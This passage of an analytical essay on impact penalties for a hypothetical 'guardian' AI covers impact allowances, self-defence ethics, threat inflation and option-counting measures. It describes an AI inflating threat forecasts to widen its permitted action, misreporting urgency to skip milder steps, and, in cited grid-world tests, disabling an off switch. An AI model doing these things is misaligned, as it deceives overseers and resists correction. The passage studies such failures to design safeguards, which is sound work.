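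The incentives favour that developer. In the laboratory example, a lower λ raises the success rate by nine percentage points, which is easy to advertise, while other people bear the loss when harmless laboratories close. Turner also listed the time needed to train an AI if its designers start with a strong penalty and relax it slowly. Developers who follow the careful procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein describe would therefore fall behind a rival who guesses a low λ.

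A guardian could stop the careless developer, but that would be a large intervention against a threat whose size the guardian has to estimate itself. With a strong penalty, it might only send a warning. Its designers would then have a good reason to lower λ, and could themselves make the penalty too weak.

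## Letting permitted impact grow with the threat

A fixed impact limit is too low for some emergencies, so designers could let the limit rise with the danger. An impact allowance does this. It is a version of the limited "budget" of impact that Amodei and colleagues mention, except that it grows with the estimated threat. In a simple version, invented for illustration,

allowance = k × p × H

Here p is the estimated probability of the catastrophe if the guardian does nothing, H is the harm the catastrophe would do, and k is a factor the designers choose. The stake is p × H. The guardian picks the action with the highest expected task reward among those whose impact is within the allowance. Preventing the outbreak does not count as impact.

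In the laboratory example the stake is 100, so with k at 0.5 the allowance is 50. The guardian may therefore freeze the one laboratory but not close them all. Any k from 0.1 to just below 1 gives the same result. The table shows how large the stake must be before the guardian chooses each option, under this allowance and under a fixed penalty of λ = 1.

| Option (invented numbers) | Impact | Stake needed, allowance of half the stake | Stake needed, λ = 1 |
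|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the authorities | 1 | 2 | above 3.3 |
| Freeze that laboratory | 10 | 20 | above 15 |
| Close every such laboratory | 100 | 200 | above 1,000 |

Because the stake includes the probability of harm, the allowance also deals with false alarms. If the outbreak would do 100 units of harm, the guardian may not freeze anything unless the outbreak is at least 20% likely. The threat-response baseline let it freeze a laboratory without penalty even when a threat was very unlikely. The allowance also grows in larger emergencies. If six laboratories each pose a threat with a stake of 100, the allowance rises to 300, and freezing all six uses only 60.

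An allowance limits the guardian's impact but gives it no reason to stay well below the limit. In the last row of the table, the threat is one laboratory with a stake of 300, and the allowance is 150. The guardian closes every laboratory in the world to gain nine percentage points of safety.

### Proportionality and necessity

The ethics of self-defence has a separate condition for each half of this problem. Force is proportionate if the threat is serious enough to justify that much harm. It is necessary, in the simplest sense, if nothing less harmful would avert the threat. A defender who can save his life either by killing his attacker or by breaking her leg must break her leg, even if killing her would be proportionate.

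Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, argues that this simple account of necessity fails when the options have different chances of success. Suppose the defender can either disarm the attacker, breaking her rib, or shoot her dead. Disarming works half the time and shooting works 90% of the time. If he must choose the least harmful act that could work, he has to disarm her, even if disarming worked only one time in ten.

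Lazar then considers a rule that lets the defender do whatever is most likely to work, as long as the harm is proportionate. The defender would have to spare the attacker only if a milder option were at least as likely to work. But that rule would justify killing her even if disarming her worked 85% of the time. An impact allowance on its own would likewise let the AI take a drastic action when a milder one would probably work.

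His own answer is to compare each option with every milder one and ask whether the extra harm it averts justifies the extra harm it inflicts. In one of his examples, a defender can inflict 10 units of harm to avert 10, or inflict 15 to avert 14. The second option is unnecessary because it inflicts five more units to avert only four more. The global closure fails this test in the laboratory example, since its 90 extra units of impact avert only 9 more units of expected harm. At a stake of 10,000 it would pass, if a unit of impact counts as much as a unit of harm.

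A penalty of λ = 1 makes exactly this comparison. Designers could therefore use the penalty to enforce necessity and the allowance to enforce proportionality. At a stake of 300, the allowance would permit the global closure, but the freeze would still score higher under the penalty, by 260 to 197. If the designers had set λ too low, at 0.05, the guardian would prefer the closure at a stake of 100, but the allowance of 50 would forbid it. Lazar also argues that if a defender could choose to do no harm, any harm that is necessary in his sense is automatically proportionate. By the same reasoning, a guardian with the right λ would not need an allowance, but an allowance is useful because designers may get λ wrong.

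Unlike a deviation measure, Lazar's notion of harm is morally weighted, so harm to an attacker counts for less than harm to a bystander. McMahan holds in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break a threatener's arm rather than cause a lesser harm to an innocent bystander, because the threatener has made himself liable to it. An ordinary impact penalty would favor the lesser harm to the bystander. If the guardian could also stop the release by cutting off the power to a hospital next door, with the same chance of success and an impact of 8, it would do that instead of freezing the laboratory. Designers could give harm to innocent parties more weight, but they would have to decide who is innocent and how much more that harm should count.

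### Fixed steps

Police rules mostly increase the permitted force in steps. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990), officers should first try non-violent means as far as possible. They may use force only if other means "remain ineffective or without any promise of achieving the intended result". They may use firearms against people only when there is a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and less extreme means are insufficient. Governments should also equip officers with as broad a range of means as possible, so that they have less harmful options than a gun.

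A guardian could follow a similar ladder, moving from a warning to a freeze to a global closure only after the milder step has failed or someone has shown that it can't work. If each step succeeds or fails independently, with the warning working 30% of the time and the freeze 90%, a warning followed by a freeze stops the release 93% of the time. The expected impact is 8, which is 1 for the warning plus a 70% chance of another 10 for the freeze. Freezing at once is less likely to succeed (90%) and has a higher impact (10). Adding the closure as a third step stops the release 99.9% of the time at an expected impact of 15, while closing every laboratory immediately stops it 99% of the time at an impact of 100. However, an allowance of 50 would rule out the third step, because the closure itself has an impact of 100.

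Unlike points on a continuous scale, steps can be observed by other people. They can see whether the authorities acted on a warning, but a probability exists only in the guardian's forecast. If there is enough time, the guardian also has no reason to botch the warning, since a warning that works earns the full reward. People can require human approval at each step, or review the guardian's actions afterwards. The United Nations principles call for a report and an effective review whenever force causes injury or death, and for independent authorities who can take jurisdiction.

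The drawback of a ladder is that its steps are coarse. If nobody has built a way to freeze a single laboratory, the next step after a warning is a global closure. A continuous allowance has a similar problem here because the guardian has only three actions, but with finer options, it would let the guardian match its response more closely to the stake.

### When the threat moves faster than the steps

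The guardian has to wait to find out that a warning has failed. Let q be the probability that, when the warning fails, the release happens before the guardian can take the next step. The warning and the freeze together then stop the release with a probability of

0.93 − 0.63 × q

This is about 62% at q = 50% and falls to 30% at q = 100%, where the freeze always comes too late. Freezing at once works 90% of the time, so waiting improves the odds only if q is below about 5%. If impact also counts, at λ = 1, waiting is worthwhile for q up to about 9%. A strict ladder is therefore a good rule for slow threats but a very bad one for fast ones.

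The police rules allow for this. Officers don't have to try milder means that have no prospect of working. They normally have to give a clear warning before they shoot, but they may skip it if the delay would put someone at risk of death or serious harm. A guardian would need the same exception. But the exception depends on a forecast, so a guardian could go straight to the stronger measure by reporting that there was no time for the milder one.

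The law of self-defence also requires, as a safeguard, that the attack be imminent. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping this requirement, because if force really is necessary to stop an attack, a rule against using it until the attack is imminent forbids the only defence there is. This fits the laboratory example, where locking the doors may be useless once someone has opened the vial. But the requirement also limits how far ahead the defender has to predict, and without it the justification for force depends much more on the quality of the forecast. The article itself points towards implications for preventive war, or war against threats that are not imminent.

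Moral theory offers little help with the numbers. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, points out that all self-defence is pre-emptive, since the defender acts before the attack he fears. Yet almost nobody in the large literature on self-defence has asked how probable the attack must be to justify acting, a question that a guardian's designers would have to answer.

### Threat inflation

If the guardian's own forecasts set its allowance, an overestimate gives it more freedom to act. When the true stake is 100, a report of 200 doubles the allowance to 100, and the guardian may then close every laboratory as well as freeze one. Its expected reward rises from 90 to 99. A fixed penalty of λ = 1 would fail to prevent the closures only if the report were more than ten times the true stake, rather than twice. This is a strong reason not to replace the penalty with an allowance, although the two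 can work together.

Political scientists call the human version of this problem threat inflation. *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) lists four signs, any one of which distinguishes it from ordinary caution: claims more extreme than disinterested experts would find plausible, worst-case claims on many unrelated questions, a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence, and circular arguments. An inflated forecast can have at least three causes, which need different remedies.

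One cause is deliberate exaggeration. Kaufmann's example is the American debate of 2002 and 2003 over invading Iraq. He argues that President George W. Bush and his senior officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein since early 2001, and then chose intelligence for its political usefulness. Vice President Dick Cheney said that Hussein would acquire nuclear weapons "fairly soon". But inspectors had dismantled Iraq's earlier nuclear programme in the 1990s, and in the autumn of 2002 the CIA estimated that Iraq would need at least four to eight years to produce enough material for one weapon. Officials also used circular reasoning, citing Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

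According to Kaufmann, people inside and outside the government had the information to refute nearly all of these claims before the war. He argues that they failed to do so partly because the administration controlled the intelligence services and could publish only what suited it. The White House also had more authority than its critics, and the press, independent experts and the opposition did not act as the check described in democratic theory. The shock of the September 11 attacks may also have made the public less sceptical. Krebs and Kaufmann disagree about the role of public debate in *Selling the Market Short* (2005), so Kaufmann's explanation is not the only one.

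A guardian could have the same advantages to a greater degree. Its sensors might be the only source of information about a threat, and a record of apparent successes would lead people to trust its warnings over any critic's doubts. But it would exaggerate on purpose only if it wanted more freedom to act and understood how its reports increased that freedom.

The second cause, training that rewards alarm, requires no intention to mislead. Designers who fear a missed catastrophe more than a false alarm may penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If the penalty per unit is nine times as large for underestimates, the guardian does best by reporting a figure that it thinks has a 90% chance of being at least as high as the truth. Suppose the true stake lies between half and twice the guardian's middle estimate about two thirds of the time. The best report is then about 2.4 times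 the middle estimate, which is enough to permit the global closure.

Training could have this effect even if the designers weighted both kinds of error equally. The trainers would notice an outbreak that the guardian missed, but a needless freeze looks like a success, so they would record few of the false alarms.

Human institutions face a similar pressure. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* attributes American threat inflation to the country's power, which spreads the costs of an expansive foreign policy widely and concentrates its benefits. The few who benefit have a reason to organize and promote fear, while those who bear the costs have little reason to resist. A company that sold a guardian's services would be among the few who benefit, and it might also have trained the guardian.

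The third cause is selection, which can mislead even an honest forecaster. Suppose the guardian watches 1,000 laboratories, each with a true stake of 100. It estimates each stake separately and is typically off by a factor of two, too low as often as too high. About 160 of the estimates will be more than twice the true value, and under the allowance any one of these permits the guardian to close every laboratory in the world.

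The largest of 1,000 estimates will typically be about nine times too high. If the errors follow a bell curve on a scale where each standard deviation is a doubling, the largest error will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the middle, and 2 to the power of 3.2 is about 9.2. A penalty of λ = 1 would usually still hold at that level, but there is roughly a 36% chance that at least one estimate is more than ten times too high. The guardian will look first at the threats that seem worst, so the estimates it acts on are the ones most likely to be badly wrong.

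### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Designers could reward the guardian for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for reporting what it really believes. A common version penalizes the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Reporting a probability that is too high or too low by d then raises the expected penalty by d².

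The scoring penalty is a weak deterrent against exaggerating rare threats. Suppose an outbreak would do 10,000 units of harm and the guardian estimates its probability at 1%, so the stake is again 100. If the guardian reports 2%, it doubles its allowance and gains 9 in expected reward, while its expected scoring penalty rises by only 0.0001. Designers would have to multiply the scoring penalty by more than 90,000 to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

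A score with that much weight would give the guardian a reason to let an outbreak happen. If it forecast a 99% chance of a release and then stopped the release, the forecast would count as wrong and the guardian would lose about 88,000, far more than the 10,000 it could earn for stopping the release. Designers could score only the cases in which the guardian does not intervene, but these are mostly the ones it considered harmless, so its alarming reports would go unchecked.

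Rare threats also provide very little data. The chance of 100 such cases passing without a release is 37% if the true probability is 1% each time and 13% if it is 2%, so that result would favour the honest forecast over the doubled one by less than three to one. Scoring rules are more useful for common events such as minor laboratory accidents. With enough of these, the guardian could even learn to discount its own highest estimates, because doing so would improve its score. Nobody could check in advance whether it would do the same for a new kind of catastrophe.

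### Asking other forecasters

A separate forecaster with nothing to gain from the guardian's freedom would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate. It can also correct the overestimate that comes from picking out the threat that looks worst. When the guardian picks the worst-looking of 1,000 equal threats, a fresh estimate with independent errors has only about a one-in-six chance of being more than double the true value. Averaging it with the original estimate would lose most of this benefit. If the original is nine times the true value and the fresh one is about right, the average is about five times the true value. When designers set the allowance, they should therefore ignore the estimate that singled out the threat.

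Independent forecasters may still make the same mistake, as American intelligence agencies did with the "missile gap", the false belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental missiles. In 1959 the agencies forecast that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 such missiles on launchers by mid-1961, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959). Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* recounts that by 1960 the agencies disagreed, with the Air Force expecting about 200 by that date, the Army and Navy about 50, and the CIA a number in between.

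The Air Force was the service most likely to gain from a large Soviet threat, and comparing its forecast with the others did expose a difference. But even the lowest forecast was far too high. New information reduced the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A later estimate, also published by the State Department, found that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile on only four launchers. The forecasters had different interests but lacked the same facts, and much of the correction came from satellite photographs. Several AI forecasters trained on similar data, or dependent on the guardian's sensors, would probably also make the same errors as one another.

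Having several forecasters also lets a guardian choose the estimate that suits it. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, describes how John F. Kennedy relied on the Air Force's figures as a presidential candidate. If five forecasters each have typical errors of a factor of two, the highest of their estimates is typically about 2.2 times the true value. That overestimate would be enough to let a guardian that could choose among them close every laboratory. Thielmann also finds it difficult to reach a firm conclusion about the Air Force's motives, and designers would have the same trouble telling a guardian's exaggeration from its honest mistakes.

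### Discounting for selection

If designers know how many threats the guardian has compared, they can reduce its highest estimate accordingly. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the highest estimate among 10 equal threats will be about three times too large, among 1,000 about nine times, and among a million about 28 times. If a guardian examined a million possible threats but reported only 1,000, designers would divide its highest estimate by about nine instead of 28.

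The right discount also depends on how much threats actually differ. In the example they are all equal, so the best correction is to ignore the individual estimates and use the average. If real threats varied as much as the errors do, an estimate nine times the average would, on average, belong to a threat about three times as serious as the average. Dividing the estimate by nine would then leave the guardian underprepared for a dangerous laboratory. Researchers can measure the variation among common threats, but they would have to guess it for threats that have never occurred, and that guess would matter as much as the estimate.

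### Requiring evidence

Another approach would tie the impact allowance to specified evidence instead of the guardian's own estimate of the threat. Similarly, in Lazar's account, necessity depends on what a reasonable agent would conclude from the evidence available to the defender, rather than on what the defender believes.

Suppose one laboratory in 1,000 is dangerous. A test, such as a search of its purchases for suspicious materials, flags a dangerous laboratory 90% of the time and a harmless one 1% of the time. A flagged laboratory has only about an 8% chance of being dangerous, because harmless laboratories far outnumber dangerous ones. If an outbreak would do 100 units of harm, the allowance is about 4, enough for a warning but not a freeze. If a second, independent test of the same quality also flags the laboratory, the probability rises to 89% and the allowance to about 45, so the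 guardian may freeze the laboratory. Designers could use a series of such tests to decide when the guardian may take larger actions.

Nobody knows how often the tests for a new kind of threat are wrong. If each test flags harmless laboratories 10% of the time instead of 1%, a laboratory that tests positive twice has only about a 7.5% chance of being dangerous. The allowance should then be under 4, and a guardian that assumed 1% would freeze many harmless laboratories.

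Adversaries can also make a threat look smaller or larger than it is. A careful attacker leaves few traces, so a high threshold for evidence delays the guardian. Other adversaries want to look more dangerous than they are. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and according to Thielmann he told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

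How much impact is permitted then depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Bird and Bird observe that American analysts had to prove that the Soviet Union had no large missile force, which only photographs of every possible site could have done. If laboratories had to prove their innocence in the same way, the guardian could justify almost any amount of surveillance. An evidence threshold avoids this by making the guardian prove the danger, but it also means that the guardian will miss some real threats.

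### Capping the allowance

A cap is the simplest remedy and the only one that needs no track record. If the allowance can never exceed 50, the guardian can't close every laboratory however high its estimate is, whether it lied, learned to be alarmist or made an honest mistake. A cap also keeps a far-fetched catastrophe with an enormous H from producing a large allowance.

The cap does harm when a very large threat is real. At a true stake of 10,000 and λ = 1, closing every laboratory scores 9,800 and freezing one scores 8,990, so the cap lowers the score by 810. If the guardian reports 10,000 when the true stake is 100, the cap replaces a needless global closure, which scores −1, with a freeze, which scores 80, for a gain of 81. If these are the only two possibilities, the cap does more good than harm as long as fewer than one in eleven such reports is correct. For a kind of catastrophe that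 has never happened, there is no record from which to estimate that fraction. Designers might still prefer the cap and let people raise it in an emergency, but those people would have to judge whether the same report is correct.

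## Disarming a dangerous actor when the penalty protects options

An allowance or a cap limits how much impact a guardian may have, but the deviation measure determines what counts as impact. Taking away someone's weapon counts under any measure that protects her options, because she can no longer do what the weapon let her do. Such a measure treats the option of shooting a neighbour the same as the option of shooting at a target. The penalty for disarming her can be large or almost zero, depending largely on whose options the measure counts.

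### Whose options the measures count

Relative reachability counts the states of the world that the AI itself can still bring about. Suppose the guardian in the laboratory example learns that an employee has taken home a vial of the pathogen. If the guardian locks the vial in a safe it can open, it can still give the vial back. It can therefore still reach every state it could reach before, so the penalty is zero if reachability is not discounted for time.

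By the same reasoning, much worse acts also incur little penalty. A guardian that locks everyone in a city in their homes can let them out again, so it can still reach every state it could reach before. Discounting for the time a reversal takes makes little difference. With the factor of 0.99 per step that Krakovna and colleagues used in some of their experiments, any change that the guardian can fully reverse in five steps incurs a penalty of at most 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.05, out of a maximum of 1. The penalty is also smallest for the most powerful guardian, because it can repair the most.

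AUP tracks how well the AI could pursue a set of other goals, so the penalty depends on which goals are in the set. If none of them involves the vial or its owner, taking the vial incurs almost no penalty. But if the owner has threatened to wreck the guardian's computers, disarming her makes nearly every goal easier for the guardian to reach. The penalty is then large, because AUP penalizes gains as well as losses.

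Krakovna and colleagues ran one test in which a person could lose an option. An agent could disable a switch that would otherwise end its run before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch, while agents penalized for either losing or gaining options left it alone. Disabling the switch takes an option away from whoever holds it but gives the agent more options, so a measure that counts only the agent's losses leaves out the person's loss.

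*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) had already objected that such methods consider only the agent's own future abilities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the same objection to relative reachability and AUP, and proposes measuring what people can achieve instead.

### Ten people and a vial

Suppose ten people have eight options each, 80 in all. One of them owns the vial, and four of her options depend on it: releasing the pathogen, threatening to release it, selling it or studying it. If she releases it, the other nine people lose 60 of their 72 options. She keeps all eight of hers because she has vaccinated herself and kept a sample.

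| Choice (invented numbers) | Options left just after the choice | Options left after the planned release |
|---|---|---|
| Take the vial | 76 | 76 |
| Do nothing | 80 | 20 |

A snapshot taken now favours doing nothing, because disarming the vial's owner takes away four of her options and nobody else has lost any yet. Comparing what eventually happens in each case favours disarming her by 56 options. When the release is uncertain, disarming her still leaves more options on average if the chance of release is above 4/60, or about 7%.

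The comparison has to cover a long enough period. Over 30 days, taking the vial removes 4 × 30 = 120 option-days, and a release removes 60 for each day that remains after it. Disarming removes fewer option-days only if the release would happen more than two days before the end of the period. If the period ends before the release, the comparison leaves out the harm from the release, as the snapshot does.

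But looking ahead isn't enough by itself. Relative reachability ignores gains, so if designers applied its formula to people's options with an inaction baseline, the 60 options saved would not count. The guardian's penalty would still be 4/80 for taking the vial and zero for standing by. A measure that penalizes both gains and losses would raise the penalty for taking the vial to 64/80. Disarming scores better than standing by only if the measure subtracts losses from gains or compares both futures with the starting state, in which everyone still has eight options.

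A snapshot can also do better if it weights each option by how likely a person is to achieve it. Heitzig and Potham define a person's capability for a goal as the probability that she will attain it, discounted for delay, given how everyone else is likely to behave. Under that definition, the nine neighbours have already lost some capability while the vial is in private hands. But the proposal has a serious gap for a guardian, because its AI forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals and instead averages over the goals that other people might have. It would treat an owner who has announced an attack much like one who collects vials, unless its model of human behaviour took the announcement into account.

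### Measuring a bystander's influence

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to people whom an AI affects but does not serve. Yang and colleagues simulated an assistant, a user and a bystander in a small grid, where the user and the bystander walk to goal squares and boxes can block their way. They trained some assistants to increase the user's influence over future events and others to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither kind of training took the bystander into account.

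They measured influence by "effective empowerment", the amount of information that a person's actions carry about the state of the world a few steps later. If she chooses at random among four moves that lead to four different squares, her influence is 2 bits. If every move leaves her on the same square, it is 0. They looked three steps ahead, added up the results over an episode, and compared two assistants:

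disempowerment = bystander's influence with a random assistant − bystander's influence with the trained assistant

This can reveal a loss that relative reachability and AUP miss. If an assistant carried the bystander around the grid, she might still reach any square, but her own choices would no longer determine which one.

The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander, with 100 layouts in each row.

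| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's influence | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More power did not always make matters worse. An assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. But the ability to freeze the bystander for three steps was disastrous when the assistant also had a goal to serve. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The assistants in the other column learned from a measure that already assumed the bystander moved randomly, which may have given them less reason to freeze the bystander.

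The program that generated the layouts was designed to put the user where boxes could trap it, so the percentages are not rates for shared spaces in general. They also depend on which assistant is used as the reference. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box and the assistant left it there. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant sometimes moves the box. It probably would not have counted if the reference were an assistant that does nothing.

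A guardian that protects one client could fail in the same way as the assistant that froze the bystander. Adding the bystander's influence to the penalty would discourage this, but it would also discourage disarming. The owner of the vial is also a bystander, and the penalty would count her reduced ability to act regardless of what she was going to do.

The count also doesn't show which things she can do. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment may stay the same if an agent replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, destroying the vase in the process. They regard this as a flaw, and it is one when the aim is to protect vases, but it has some appeal for disarmament. The guardian could take the vial and give its owner four harmless options in return, such as a place in a secure laboratory, and her total would still be eight. But the same rule would also let the guardian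 take her medicine if it gave her something, such as a bicycle, that added as many options as she lost.

### Counting some people for more

Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. They tried this in 106 layouts where an assistant trained only on the user's influence had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's influence rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user earned less reward. They note that no ground truth exists for choosing the weights.

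*Be Considerate* gives each person a "caring coefficient", a weight on how well that person fares. One of its examples is close to disarmament. Three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. The acting agent crosses the garden if it gives the owner a weight of 0, and walks around it at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, it loses 50 to build a fence that forces the third agent to take the longer path too. The fence prevents one more crossing, so it is worth building only if the owner's weight is above 2.5, or slightly more once the third agent's detour is counted. The weight therefore determines whether the agent only avoids doing harm itself or also restricts someone else to prevent it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are hard to set because different people's rewards may be on very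 different scales.

A plain count of options has a more basic problem. It would let the guardian take all eight options from a harmless person if each of the other nine gained one. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, prevent this by making each option count for more the fewer a person has. In a simplified version of their formula, covering a single moment, the AI tries to keep this sum low:

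sum of 1/n over all people, where n is the number of options a person can be sure of achieving

In the vial example, the sum starts at 10/8, or 1.25. Taking the vial leaves its owner with four options and raises the sum by 0.125. An outbreak that left six people with one option each and three with two would raise the sum by 6.375. The table shows how likely a release has to be before each response is worthwhile, if either response is certain to prevent it.

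| Response (invented numbers) | Options removed | Chance of release needed, plain count | Chance needed, sum of 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the vial | 4 | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Confine its owner to one option | 7 | 11.7% | 13.7% |

The formula makes the guardian quicker to take a weapon and slower to lock up its owner, which seems right. The guardian takes the vial sooner because the outbreak would leave six people with no real choice.

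The penalty also protects a person's last choice. Reducing someone from two options to one raises the sum by 0.5, and no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can make up for that. The 2026 paper generalizes the rule with a parameter ξ (1 in the formula above) that sets how strongly the AI favours the least free. No gain to as many as 2^ξ − 1 other people, each starting with two options, can justify taking someone's last choice. To protect the owner of the vial against gains to her nine neighbours, ξ would have to be at least 3.3. This protection doesn't hold when the AI is preventing losses to others. If two neighbours are each about to lose their last choice, taking hers to save theirs still improves the total. A guardian needs this exception, but it also gives a guardian that misjudges the threat a reason to confine an innocent person.

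The evidence for the approach is thin. In the 2025 experiment, a robot in a grid learned in all five runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Only one person was present, so nobody's options conflicted with anyone else's. Heitzig and Potham hypothesize that their AI will be reluctant to give people the means to harm others, but they offer no formal analysis. They also say they have not yet investigated people's ability to influence one another's power, which is central to disarmament.

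### A list of dangerous options

Designers could instead give some options less weight, whoever holds them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state in relative reachability and learning the weights from human feedback, since people value some states much more than others. If releasing the pathogen, threatening to release it and selling it each had a weight of zero, the guardian's penalty for taking the vial would count one lost option, studying the pathogen, instead of four.

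A weight of zero is safer than a negative weight. A negative weight would reward the guardian for every dangerous option it removed, so the guardian would have a reason to search homes for vials even when nobody had threatened anyone. With a weight of zero, the guardian gains nothing from disarming people unless it has a threat to stop, but it also has no reason to leave them their weapons. If all ten people owned a vial, it could take every one and be penalized only for the lost research.

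Weighting "dangerous" options differently brings back the value judgement that the penalty was meant to avoid. A government that chose the weights could classify printing presses as dangerous, along with pathogens, and a guardian would then confiscate presses without lowering its score.

An unweighted count is not neutral either, because it depends on how the options are divided. The vial gives its owner four options only because the example divides its uses that way. If threatening each of her nine neighbours counted separately, she would have 12 options that depend on the vial, and the penalty for disarming her would be three times as large. If all the vial's uses counted as one option, the penalty would be a quarter as large. Designers who refuse to choose weights still choose them when they decide what counts as one option, and that choice is harder to inspect or dispute than a written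 list of weights.

A narrow list of dangerous options may also be much easier to write than a full account of human values, because its omissions do less damage. If an account of values leaves something out, the AI has no reason to protect it. The list only reduces the penalty for removing the options on it, so if its writers forget a new kind of weapon, the guardian incurs the full penalty for taking that weapon away but can still do so when the threat is serious. Mistaken entries do more harm than missing ones, so designers have good reason to keep the list short.

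In Balogh's small world, a short, fixed "vocabulary of harm" covered everything that could happen to a person who asked for water: relief, no harm, a missed deadline or poisoning. Balogh argues that designers have to supply less than one might expect, and reports no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But in other worlds Balogh describes, with two simultaneous requests or a limited stock, the AI's original description of a situation omits a distinction that has become important. A list of dangerous options would become incomplete in the same way, as people found new uses for ordinary things.

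### Knowledge that is also useful

The list works best for things that have few uses other than harm. Suppose instead that all ten people know a laboratory technique that gives each of them two of their eight options, making a vaccine and making a weapon (again with invented numbers). The guardian cannot make them forget the technique, but it can confiscate the equipment, which takes away 20 of the 80 options. If an attack would destroy 60, confiscation leaves more options on average only when an attack is more than 33% likely. Giving the weapon options a weight of zero halves the loss from confiscation and lowers the threshold to 17%.

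Both figures leave out what the vaccine is for. Let p be the chance of an attack and q the chance of a natural outbreak that would do the same damage and that only the vaccine could prevent. With the weapon options at zero, confiscation is worthwhile if

60p > 10 + 60q

so p must exceed q by at least a sixth. If natural outbreaks are as likely as attacks, the guardian should leave the equipment alone. A count that treats "make a vaccine" as one option like any other will miss this, because most of its value lies in the options it preserves for other people.

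Unlike in the vial case, a snapshot penalizes the guardian too little for suppressing unpublished knowledge. Suppose only one person has discovered the technique, and publishing it would give each of the other nine two new options. If the guardian blocks publication, a snapshot counts only one lost option, the discoverer's freedom to publish, because the others never had the technique. Comparing the futures with and without the block also counts the 18 options the others would have gained. A snapshot therefore makes the guardian too reluctant to take weapons and too ready to suppress discoveries.

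Counting options works best when the weapon needs something that the vaccine doesn't, such as a device for spraying the pathogen. Confiscating the devices removes ten dangerous options without affecting the vaccine, so even an unweighted penalty steers the guardian towards taking them instead of the shared equipment.

Where the two uses need exactly the same things, the guardian has to predict which use each person will choose. It could restrict only the person it suspects, which removes two options instead of 20 but fails if it suspects the wrong person. In the unweighted example, if one of the ten is certain to attack, restricting everyone saves 60 options and removes 20. Restricting one suspect does better only if the guardian is more than 70% sure it has the right person.

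## Penalties on power and the capabilities a protector must keep ready

A guardian needs power of its own to lock a laboratory or confiscate a vial. Relative reachability would not penalize it for gaining that power, but AUP would, and Alex Turner has come to see limiting an AI's power as AUP's main purpose.

### How AUP became a penalty on power

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, started from a different concern. They treated the design of a reward as a game with many rounds: the designers write a reward, the agent pursues it, and the designers notice a mistake and correct it. The correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment that the corrected goal requires. The agent should therefore remain able to pursue a goal that nobody has given it yet. Their penalty for an action a is

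penalty(a) = λ × Σ |V(a, g) − V(nothing, g)| / Σ V(nothing, g)

Here V(a, g) is the most reward the agent could still collect for goal g after taking action a, and both sums run over a set of other goals. In the small grid worlds tested, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough.

This explains why the penalty should count losses of ability, but not why it should count gains, since nobody minds if the agent gets better at the correct goal. The proposed reason for penalizing gains too is that people must remain able to make the correction. An agent that hides in the factory to avoid shutdown keeps all its abilities, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

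A later paper makes the tension more precise. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, use this definition of an agent's power in a state s:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over goals g of [V(s, g) − R(s, g)]

R(s, g) is the reward for goal g in the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The first factor converts a total over all future steps into a per-step figure. They prove that an agent that will learn its true goal later does best by balancing present reward against its power at that later time. The reward formula they derive resembles AUP without the vertical bars, so it rewards gains in power instead of penalizing them. They warn that an agent maximizing its own power may prevent people from correcting it, which the bars in AUP protect against.

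Turner has since conjectured that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because power helps with almost any goal. If so, an agent with no reason to gain power would have no reason to cause a catastrophe. His thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the AUP paper as a chapter.

### The off-switch tests

The 2019 paper tested this reasoning in a grid world where the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables a switch. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to accept shutdown and earn no reward.

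| What the penalty counts | Baseline | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only (relative reachability) | Inaction | Disables the switch |
| Losses only (AUP variant) | Stepwise inaction | Disables the switch |
| Gains and losses | Inaction | Leaves it alone |
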